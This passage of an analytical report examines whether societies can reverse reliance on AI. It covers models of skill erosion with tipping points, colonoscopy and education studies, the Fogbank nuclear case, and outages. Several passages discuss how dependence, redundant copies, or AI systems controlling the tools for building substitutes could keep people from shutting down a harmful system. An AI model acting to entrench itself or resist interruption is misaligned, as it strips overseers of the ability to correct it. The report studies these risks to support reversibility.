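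Better monitoring shortens the delay before feedback, and early-warning signals might shorten it further, but neither will help much if withdrawal takes longer than the whole window. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) similarly argue in *Turning back from the brink* that avoiding an ecosystem collapse also depends on policy processes that let society respond faster to a warning. Even before it knows of any problem, a government can shorten the time withdrawal would take, for instance by keeping a tested plan for running the benefits office without AI.

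An organisation that misses the window can no longer recover just by stopping its use of AI and waiting, but Battu lists other means of correction, including apprenticeships, retraining and protected time for practice. In the late case above, capacity is 0.025 when AI use ends. If the organisation then raised exploration from 0.85 to 0.95, the threshold would drop from 0.046 to 0.013, and capacity would recover. The same effort would fail once capacity had fallen below 0.013. Battu's threshold is therefore a point of no return for an organisation that only withdraws its AI systems, while one that also retrains people reaches that point later.

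### How much depends on the assumptions

The threshold in Battu's model comes from the assumption that rebuilding is harder from a low base, and its position depends heavily on how much harder. Changing only the exponent gives these results:

| Exponent | Tipping point (AI use) | Threshold without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

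With an exponent of 1.5, an organisation would have to lose 99.8% of its capacity to cross the threshold. With an exponent of 3, losing about three quarters is enough. Battu chose 2 because it makes the mathematics transparent, not because anyone has measured it. The argument about mentors and routines makes an exponent above 1 plausible in some occupations, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 1.2 or 3.

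Battu also did not calibrate the other parameters to data, so "eight time units" could mean months or decades. One unit is the time in which capacity would fall to 37% of its starting level if all exploration stopped. If that took a year in some occupation, and the other parameters were also right, the window at AI use of 0.8 would be about eight years. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) did fit a related model to measured skill loss, and they also found a nearly irreversible state of dependence.

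A threshold can arise even if skill is no harder to rebuild from a low level. In the model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), people relearn fastest when their skill is lowest, but they also copy peers who earn more. Someone who gives up AI in a population that relies on it starts with almost no skill, so they earn little and few people copy them. They often go back to AI before they become skilled enough to attract more imitators. The population returns to independent work only if those who stay off AI become skilled enough, on average, to earn more than AI users.

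In Lambiotte's basic version, experts switch to AI only if it earns more than expert work, which is worth 1. But once everyone relies on AI, people return to independent work only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold to 0.49, which makes a return easier, while doubling the speed of skill loss leaves it unchanged. Frigerio and colleagues found a similar gap in a worked example with crowding, where people switched to AI at a value of about 0.93 and returned at about 0.33.

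Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, by raising the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2 and then returning it to 0.6. After 15 time units at the higher value, every simulated population returned to independent work. After 16 units, 30% of them stayed with AI, and after 17 all did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, as Lambiotte supposes for illustration, the critical period would be roughly four months. When skills are lost at a quarter of the speed, the advantage has to last about 37 units to have this effect. This model is not calibrated to data either, but it reproduces Battu's main result from a different assumption, which makes the result less dependent on how people relearn. However, it newly assumes that people mostly copy whatever is currently most rewarding and don't plan ahead. A government that subsidised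 people while they relearned could break that pattern.

Both models so far assume that using AI means practising less, but it might not. Battu's result reverses if the AI encourages exploration, for example by asking users for their own diagnosis before showing an answer, or by offering several competing explanations for them to test. Suppose each unit of AI use added 0.10 to exploration instead of removing 0.60. At AI use of 0.8, the stable capacity would then be 0.981, higher than without AI, and the threshold would be 0.019. The same AI model could have either effect, depending on how people work with it. Battu notes that the effect may also depend on the user, since an answer that helps an expert search further might replace a beginner's search altogether. If so, as people lost skill, AI would replace more of their searching, which would speed up the collapse.

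### What a decline without a threshold looks like

With an exponent of 1, Battu's equation describes a decline that people can always reverse. At AI use of 0.8, capacity falls from 0.956 and settles at 0.574. When AI use ends, capacity rises back above 0.9 in less than one time unit. It would recover just as fully after a hundred time units of heavy AI use. Even at full AI use, capacity would settle at 0.25 rather than collapse.

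In such a decline, the present level of AI use eventually determines the level of skill, whatever happened before. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues found this kind of relationship in shallow lakes, which ecologists generally regard as the best example of alternative stable states (*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, 2023). They compared measurements from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States with simulated lakes that did or did not have two stable states. Data from a single year were too scattered to settle the question, but as they averaged over more years, the amount of algae followed the nutrients more closely. In the 99 lakes with five-year averages, nutrients explained over 80% of the variation. The data did not form the two clusters that two separate states would have produced.

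This weakens the general case for thresholds in lakes, but it does not directly contradict the account of Lake Veluwe. Davidson and colleagues measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, and chlorophyll also fell promptly in Lake Veluwe when managers cut the phosphorus. The plants and the water's clarity lagged behind. So one part of a system may follow its cause closely while another gets stuck. In the benefits office, the number of staff could recover within months of a decision to rehire while their ability to judge unusual claims stayed low.

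A large system may also lack a sharp threshold because its parts differ. In a lake with shallow and deep areas, plants disappear from the deep water first and can survive in the shallows, which makes the loss more gradual and can remove the hysteresis. Across a whole economy, some occupations might lose their skills while others keep theirs and could help with retraining. Differences between people also mattered in Lambiotte's simulations, where populations with the same AI use and the same average skill ended in opposite states, depending on who held the skill. In one set of runs, a unit of skill held by someone working without AI contributed about three times as much to the population's recovery as a unit held by an AI user.

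Battu proposes an experiment that could show whether there is a threshold. Researchers would randomly assign teams to either long, heavy use of AI or light use, then bring them all to the same level of assistance. Every team would then work on an unfamiliar problem. If the teams did equally well, only current AI use would matter, and Battu's model would be unnecessary. A lasting difference would suggest hysteresis, particularly if retraining removed it. A difference that faded by itself would suggest only slow recovery, so the researchers would have to follow the teams long enough to see whether it faded.

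## Loss of the skills to run things without AI

Nobody has yet run the experiment Battu proposed. Researchers have mostly run narrower tests of how well people do a task without AI soon after using it. Whether those results are relevant to a point of no return depends on what has been lost. The benefits office could lose its ability to manage without AI in three ways.

Existing caseworkers could lose some of their skill. Someone who decided disputed claims for fifteen years, and has spent the last three approving an AI system's decisions, will be slow and miss things when deciding claims without it. But they would probably regain much of what they lost with some practice.

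New staff could fail to learn the skills at all. A caseworker hired after the switch to AI has seen only finished decisions. Recruits used to practise on simple claims, but the AI systems took those over first. Refresher courses would not help these caseworkers, because they never learned to decide claims themselves.

The office itself could lose its tacit knowledge and its ways of passing it on. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could, unlike explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. In the benefits office, it might include a feel for which hospital's letters understate how ill a patient is. Recruits pick this up by working beside someone who has it.

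Rust is the easiest of these losses to reverse, because people who once had the skill can rebuild it themselves. An untrained generation needs full training, which takes a minimum amount of time however much the government spends, and each year's intake adds to the number of people who need it. If the experienced caseworkers have also retired and the training posts have closed, the office must first work out again what to teach.

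The last two losses are also harder to notice. Newcomers don't get worse at anything, so a test that tracked individuals over time would show no decline. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, asks what happens when an essay or an analyst's report no longer implies that its author understood the subject. Similarly, a manager who reads a recruit's well-written case notes would have trouble telling whether the recruit could have decided the case alone.

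### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

The best-known field evidence of skills fading through disuse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had just introduced such a system. The doctors used it for only some colonoscopies, so the team could compare their unaided work before and after it was introduced.

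*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of doctors who began using AI in colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower than before its introduction. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after having used it.

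Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign patients or doctors, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further published objections from other doctors. The patients differed in ways that affect detection, and Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

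The doctors may instead have kept their skill but tried less hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that people who use such tools become less motivated and less focused when they work without them, as Lenharo reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). This matters for correction because effort could return as soon as the AI is permanently removed, while lost skill would take practice to rebuild. The Polish centres kept using the AI, so the study could not measure recovery.

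The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

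| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant, and they didn't keep it. Once the team adjusted for which doctors did the most colonoscopies in the last phase, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI. The mix of doctors explains most of the apparent gain in the 36.3% figure. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with odds from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in this group, although the two teams measured different things.

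Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial cannot confirm this because they did not test the doctors without AI during the months when the doctors were using it, so there may have been no loss to recover from. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it and may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change.

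Together, the two studies give little reason to think that some months of AI use would leave experienced staff unable to go back to working without it, but they cannot show what ten years of use would do.

### Pilots and accountants after years of automation

Airline pilots have used autopilots throughout their careers. Park and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and Schooler in which 38% of airline pilots in a simulator failed basic tests of situational awareness, which check whether a pilot knows what the aircraft is doing and what will happen next. This is a failure rate at one moment, so it measures decline only if nearly all of the pilots would have passed earlier in their careers. It also does not show how quickly a period of manual flying would have restored the skill.

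The evidence on which skills suffer is also mixed. Park and colleagues write that pilots kept their motor skills but lost the mental skills that automation had fully taken over. They cite two papers for this, but the title of one, by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), says that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots".

A group of accountants came closer to the benefits office's position, because their automated accounting software was taken away after they had used it for more than a decade. The software did not use AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, reported in 2018 that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Lenharo, who describes the study, does not say how long they took to relearn them, and a government would need that figure to set a date for withdrawing its own system.

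### Students and programmers who learn with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment in mathematics classes with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, and others with a tutor version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The classes were in Turkey and a third group practised without AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

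During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor group did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite its much higher practice scores, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students' sense of how much they had learned did not match their results.

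These students failed to acquire a skill, rather than losing one they already had, while their practice grades made them appear to be doing better than ever. The 17% figure measures performance when access ended, so it does not show whether they later caught up. They probably could have, since they still had teachers and textbooks.

Programmers show a similar pattern. In a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI system's work. The engineers were using a programming library that was new to them, so this trial too measured learning rather than the loss of existing skills. Because it gave only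 one quiz, it also cannot show whether skills recover.

Other experiments cover even shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which people solved twelve fraction problems with AI and then continued without it. They solved fewer of the remaining problems, and skipped more, than people who had never had help. Some of the gap may come from differences in who remained in each group. The researchers excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but in the AI group such people could pass by submitting the AI's answers. More people also seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, which would raise that group's average score if the weakest were the ones who left.

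*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles. In a final phase without AI, those who had earlier asked for its help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so the gap may only reflect weaker solvers asking more often. More usefully, the study found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they would do without it. An employer who has seen only assisted work would overestimate how well its staff could work without AI.

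Using AI does not always erode skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it and left no detectable loss of skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that encourages people to think about how much of a task they hand over. Those who received it did about as well without AI as people who had never used it. As with the mathematics tutor, good design prevented a loss of skill but produced no gain.

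*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* concludes that experiments like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill, which seems right. But an occupation can lose a skill even if no one forgets it. If each year's recruits learn less because AI does their practice tasks, and nobody later teaches them what they missed, the skill disappears as older workers retire. The experiments support the claim that recruits learn less, but experiments on individuals cannot show whether employers would provide the missing training, which depends on their training budgets.

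### Park, Kim and Han's model of a collapse in skill

Park and colleagues tried to work out where such losses lead over a longer period. Their model follows human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by α from the tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn slowly when H is close to 1, because there is little left to learn, and when H is close to 0, because new skill builds on old. The small number ε, normally 0.01, represents the ability of schools and training programmes to restart a skill that has almost vanished. People forget at a rate set by β, and they forget faster the more they delegate.

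In the second equation, K is the capability of the AI, measured on the same scale as H. People delegate more if the AI is better than they are or if other people delegate, and γ and δ set the strength of these two effects. For any K below 1, the model has two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. When K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable.

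The team then simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with some randomness and occasional AI failures. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when K was 0.90 and 0.045 when K was 0.95. Park and colleagues call the value of K where average capability falls most steeply, about 0.85, the critical AI capability.

The skilled state still exists at 0.85, so 0.85 is not a tipping point in the sense used above. The team explains that random variation pushes people out of the skilled state early. Their starting position also matters, and the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. With the team's standard settings, the second equation reduces delegation only if H is greater than K + D. If K is 0.90, these people would need a capability above 1.0, so they can never turn back. People who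 start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate 2% of their tasks need only 0.92, so they give up AI and keep their skill, although the AI is just as good. The 0.85 figure therefore depends on the people as well as on the AI, and a regulator could not use it as a limit on AI capability alone.

### What the data can support

Park and colleagues say evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis". The rates are also doubtful. The team calculated each from a single figure. The education rate comes from the 17% gap in the Turkish experiment, which is a difference in learning, not forgetting. The aviation rate treats a 38% failure rate on a test as if the average pilot had lost 38% of their skill. The medicine rate uses the disputed Polish result. An equation with one adjustable number can always match one observation, so these matches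 do not test the model.

A larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model has three adjustable numbers and accounts for 94.6% of the variation. But its input is each country's internet use rather than AI use, and the data end in the year ChatGPT was released. Curricula, populations and economies also changed over that period, and the pandemic disrupted schools. Park and colleagues reply that scores were already falling before the pandemic and fell more where internet use was higher, but they accept that this does not establish a cause.

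The scores also can't show whether there is a threshold. The average across the richer countries of the OECD fell by 5.6%, from 500 to 472, which is far from a collapse. A separate straight line for each country fits the data slightly more closely, but it requires 30 adjustable numbers. The school data are compatible with a decline that people could reverse at any time.

The team tried to measure K by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on four tests: general knowledge, short programming tasks, a medical licensing exam and the bar exam. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in 2023, the leading models of 2024 averaged 0.94, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in 2025. By this measure, every leading model since 2024 is well above 0.85. When K is 0.95, people in the simulation eventually keep less than 5% of full skill. People's skills might still be declining, so the absence of a collapse does not refute the simulation.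 But an exam score does not show how much of a job people can hand over to AI. The scale also stops at 1, so it cannot distinguish an AI system that equals experts from one that is far better.

The simulations of regular practice are more useful because they compare policies within the same model. The team set K at 0.90 and required people to do part of their work without AI.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Final capability |
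|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that practising on one day in five preserves 92% more capability than not practising. The percentage is large because so little capability remains without practice. Even with this practice, capability falls from about 0.8 to 0.305, a loss of over 60%. It stays above 0.5, the level the team treats as resilient, only if people do at least 40% of tasks themselves. If the model is right, practising one day in five slows a collapse without preventing it, though much less practice could be enough if people forget more slowly than the team assumes.

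The paper also claims that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but its own calculations do not support this. They give a recovery time of 28 time units if ε is 0.25 and 77.8 if ε is 0.01. The longer figure is how long capability takes to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in the first equation after people stop using AI. A supplement gives about 2,000 units for a recovery from zero, but the same equation produces about 92. Losing the skill takes longer than regaining it, since capability takes about 146 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01 even with full delegation.

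No choice of time unit makes the claim hold. If 78 units lasted two centuries, each unit would be about two and a half years long, and a decade of delegation would be only four units. People would lose about 11% of their skill in that time.

In this model, as in Lambiotte's, people stay trapped mostly because they return to AI while their skill is still low. If a government could keep them off AI for long enough, they would regain the skill. So the model mostly describes a loss that could be corrected but probably won't be.

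In the model, recovery time depends heavily on institutions. If training programmes, apprenticeships and good records kept ε at 0.10 instead of 0.01, recovery under the first equation would take about 43 units instead of 78. However, the model has no equation for ε itself, so it cannot describe an organisation that loses its teachers and records as well as its practitioners.

### Fogbank

The United States government once had to relearn how to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some of its nuclear warheads. A facility at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, and the government later closed and dismantled that facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided it needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. By then it had few records of the process, and almost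 everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors.

The NNSA saw the danger and planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years for relearning, practise in a small pilot plant that still existed, and develop a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The pilot plant did less work than intended because the money went to other warheads. The agency also dropped the substitute at first, since it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

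In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year late. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on an article by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that staff had rebuilt the process from historical records. Their Fogbank was purer than the original, but the warheads needed one of the old impurities. People working from written records can reproduce only what the writers thought to include.

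GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, not including the new factory. The NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay, which included maintaining the technicians' skills. Recovery took about eight years, from the decision to restart production until the NNSA approved the new process in 2008.

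Lost knowledge explains only part of this. GAO thought the NNSA might have avoided the delay if it had carried out its own plan, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, argued that bad management mattered at least as much as missing expertise. The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. In a statement the Center reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulty of starting a complex process from scratch, though it conceded that the retirements had made this harder. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

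So the loss was reversible, at a cost that was small for a nuclear weapons programme. Conditions were favourable, though, because the agency needed only one material, it had a pilot plant and several national laboratories, and the Navy could keep its old warheads in service in the meantime. The benefits office could not leave claims undecided for eight years. If many industries had to recover their skills at once, they would also compete for the few people able to teach those skills.

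Better records can make lost skills much easier to recover. Workers at the now-closed Rocky Flats plant in Colorado built thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail. Decades later, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still relies on those records, though its staff are weapons specialists who can supply much of what the documents leave out. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the political scientist Nick Ritchie (2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make nuclear disarmament hard to reverse, along with the loss of materials, institutions and political support. On his account, a state that had lost only the skill could probably rebuild it.

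### When another AI can do the work

If another AI can do the work, it may not matter that people have forgotten how. The regional government could buy a second supplier's AI without recruiting any caseworkers. Few people regret losing the ability to do long division, because calculators are cheap, reliable and easy to check. People might also use the time they save to learn something else. When Park and colleagues added a second skill to their model, total human capability rose modestly if people spent all the time they saved on that skill, but the gain disappeared once AI could do both.

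A replacement helps only if it does not share the fault. If both suppliers adjust their systems to reduce cost per claim, the new system will probably drive ill applicants away too. Changing the target would fix this, and the government could do that without caseworkers. A fault from training methods that all suppliers use would be much harder to escape, because every available AI might have it. A failure that disabled all the suppliers' systems at once would also be much harder to escape.

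People must also be able to tell whether the replacement does its job well. Anyone can check whether a payment arrived, but someone who has never decided a claim may be unable to judge whether a refusal was right. The programmers who learned with AI were weakest at this kind of checking.

Fogbank illustrates the difficulty. The NNSA had a possible substitute from the start, but in 2000 it could not show conclusively with its computer models that the substitute would work in the same way. The Navy preferred Fogbank because that material had a record in nuclear tests. By 2007 the substitute had become realistic enough to justify a serious attempt, largely because better models had improved people's ability to check it.

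AI might also help restore lost skills by teaching them. The students with the mathematics tutor learned as much as those who practised alone, but they also had human teachers. None of the experiments above tested whether AI can train people in an occupation that has no human experts left, where nobody could spot a mistake in the lessons.

Checking an AI's work takes far fewer people than doing the work. A benefits office that once needed several hundred caseworkers might need only twenty who regularly decide difficult claims unaided, compare their decisions with the AI's and train their successors. With those twenty and a second supplier whose system fails in different ways, the government could let the other caseworkers' skills lapse and still be able to correct the office. But it could not quickly return to running the office by hand, so it would still be vulnerable to any failure that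 affected both suppliers.

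## Dependence of critical services

Even if every caseworker in the benefits office still knew how to decide claims, the regional government might be unable to stop the AI. If the AI decided 3,000 claims a week and the caseworkers could decide only 800 in total, 2,200 people a week would go without a decision while the AI was off.

*Dependence* is the harm that would follow if people withdrew a system before a substitute was ready. How heavily a system is used is a poor guide to how much people depend on it. Millions of people might use a film recommendation system every evening and hardly suffer if it vanished. A hospital might use an AI system for only ten minutes a day to match blood donations to patients, yet be in serious trouble without it.

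Skill can also disappear without much dependence, as it did with Fogbank. Skill loss makes dependence worse because a substitute takes longer to find. But the two problems need different remedies, since a refresher course would not help an office that needs four times as many caseworkers.

### What makes withdrawal costly

The time needed to find a substitute matters most in the benefits office. Many claimants could get through a two-week delay in payment by borrowing or using savings. After two months, many would have missed rent and some would have been evicted. Harm therefore grows faster than the delay, so halving the delay would prevent more than half of the harm. Some financial regulators already make banks plan how they would leave a critical supplier.

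A shutdown costs more when other services depend on the office's decisions. Suppose the transport authority gives a free bus pass to anyone the office has approved, and hospitals waive their charges for the same people. If the office stops, so do the passes and waivers, even though nobody had complained about either. These costs fall on other organisations' budgets, so a minister who asks only the office what a shutdown would cost will get a figure that is too low.

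Services can also fail together because they share a supplier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes this kind of failure, in which one weakness disables several services, from propagation, in which the loss of one service disables the next. Simultaneous failures are therefore not enough to prove propagation.

A shared supplier makes substitutes scarcer too. If ten regions use the same system and all withdraw it in the same month, they will compete for the same few replacements. The fallback also has to be independent of whatever has gone wrong. A backup in the supplier's own data centre may go down with the original. Running extra copies of a system is a normal way to keep a service reliable, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra copies of a harmful system can make it harder to interrupt.

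Finally, competitors may keep using their AI. A haulage firm that turned off its AI route planning for two months would lose customers to firms that kept theirs. Trained human planners would not prevent this unless they were about as fast and cheap as the AI. A law that made every haulage firm stop at once would prevent it, since no firm would gain an advantage over another. As with a pause in AI development, this loss of customers depends on who else stops.

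### "Irreversible entanglement"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that these costs could eventually become prohibitive. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran an AI data company at the time. Their argument starts from the same competitive pressure as Critch's. AI systems write emails at first and later run departments and supply chains. Once they manage operations, the work moves too fast for people to follow, and people need more AI to keep up.

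At that point, the paper warns, people cannot disentangle essential infrastructure and markets from AI "without risking collapse". Livelihoods depend on automated processes, people have lost the skills to take over, and shutting the systems down becomes more disruptive each year. The paper calls this "irreversible entanglement". Armed forces cannot give up AI either, because any that did would be outmatched by those that kept it. In this account, people hand over control in small steps that each save time or money, without any AI system seizing it.

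The argument gives good reasons to expect that stopping the system would become more disruptive over time, but it doesn't establish that the result is irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption, but people can still correct a grid while it is running. The paper also doesn't estimate how quickly the disruption from stopping would grow or how severe it would become. The argument relies partly on the loss of skills, which is a separate mechanism that a government could prevent by other means.

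Sienicki and Sienicki make the weaker, more defensible claim that people can be technically able to stop a system yet face strong pressure to keep it running. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but hesitate because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, retained experts and rehearsed transitions all make interruption less disruptive. They would judge an arrangement by whether people could reverse it in practice, regardless of their formal rights.

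Sienicki and Sienicki list dependence and fallback capacity as separate influences on whether people can intervene. In their sense, a hospital depends heavily on mains electricity because so many of its functions need it, even though it has generators to fall back on. If dependence meant only the harm that losing mains power would do, the hospital would depend on the mains only to the extent that its generators fell short. Separating the two is useful because a hospital can buy generators but cannot stop needing electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they offer no way to measure either.

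### When stopping ceases to pay

A simple example shows how pressure to keep a system running could build up and later ease. The figures are invented. Stopping the system costs 5 in year 0, perhaps in billions of dollars, and the cost rises by 40% a year as more services connect to it. It levels off at 30, when everyone who could rely on the system already does. Stopping would also prevent harm, which is worth 8 in year 0 and rises by 15% a year:

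cost of stopping = 5 × 1.4ᵗ, up to a ceiling of 30

harm avoided = 8 × 1.15ᵗ

| Year | Cost of stopping | Harm avoided | Does stopping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 9.8 | 10.6 | Yes, just |
| 4 | 19.2 | 14.0 | No |
| 6 | 30.0 | 18.5 | No |
| 8 | 30.0 | 24.5 | No |
| 10 | 30.0 | 32.4 | Yes |

The damage from stopping the system equals the harm from leaving it running when (1.4/1.15)ᵗ = 8/5, after about 2.4 years. For a time after that, stopping would do more damage than it prevents. The damage from stopping reaches its ceiling after about 5.3 years, while the harm keeps growing and overtakes it after about 9.5. So for roughly seven years, a government that compares the two figures correctly will decide every year to leave the system running.

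If corrective feedback takes three years to arrive, it comes about seven months too late for stopping the system to be worthwhile. The government then has to wait another six and a half years, while people suffer the harm.

The length of the wait depends on the assumptions. If the ceiling on the disruption from stopping were 60 instead of 30, stopping would not be worthwhile again until year 14.4. If the disruption grew by 20% a year instead of 40%, it would never overtake the harm from leaving the system running, and stopping would be worthwhile throughout. If that harm levelled off at 25, below the ceiling, stopping would never become worthwhile again.

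Dependence alone would not make the divergence permanent, because people can lower the cost of stopping. In year 4, stopping costs 19.2 and prevents harm worth 14.0. If the government could spend 4 on a substitute that lowered the cost of stopping to 8, the total would be 12, and stopping would be worthwhile at once. For the divergence to become permanent, something must also keep people from building the substitute. They may have lost the skill to build one, or the system's supplier may persuade ministers not to pay for it. AI systems might control the tools and information needed to build it. A rival who refuses to stop could have a similar effect if every available substitute is worse than what the rival has.

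The seven years when stopping would not be worthwhile matter mainly because they give these other mechanisms time to take effect. In year 2, the benefits office might still have had experienced caseworkers to train recruits. By year 10, stopping would be worthwhile again, but those caseworkers would have retired.

### Two sudden outages

An outage is an unplanned withdrawal of a system. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and would not restart. CrowdStrike pulled the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, and CrowdStrike reported about ten days later that almost all were running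 again.

Organisations hit by the same CrowdStrike failure on the same morning did not suffer equally. Most of the affected US airlines were flying more or less normally within a few days. Delta cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog, and put its losses at about $500 million. Delta and CrowdStrike blamed each other, but whoever was at fault, an airline's dependence on a supplier evidently varies with its own arrangements for coping without that supplier.

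CrowdStrike's customers had system failures at the same time because they shared a supplier. An outage at Amazon's cloud computing business on 20 October 2025 instead spread from one service to the next. Two automated processes interfered with each other and left a database service in Virginia without a working internet address. Amazon's engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services relied on that database, and customers could not start new virtual servers normally until about fourteen hours after the fault began. The outage disrupted messaging apps, British banks and the UK tax authority's website.

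In both cases the original fault was fixed within three hours, but the disruption lasted much longer. A government that switched off a harmful AI system without warning could expect similar disruption. A planned withdrawal should do less harm than an outage of the same length, because people can carry it out in stages, warn users and bring in extra staff. These outages were also short, and everyone involved wanted the old service back. They show little about how much harm six months without it would have done.

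Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike after its failure. The company reported later in 2024 that it was retaining about 97% of its subscription business. That figure doesn't show whether customers thought the product was good and the mistake unlikely to recur, or whether they found it too much trouble to leave.

### Replacing LIBOR

The end of the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), an interest-rate benchmark, is a better test of the claim that people cannot withdraw something much of the economy relies on. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. The average set the interest on mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth more than $300 trillion.

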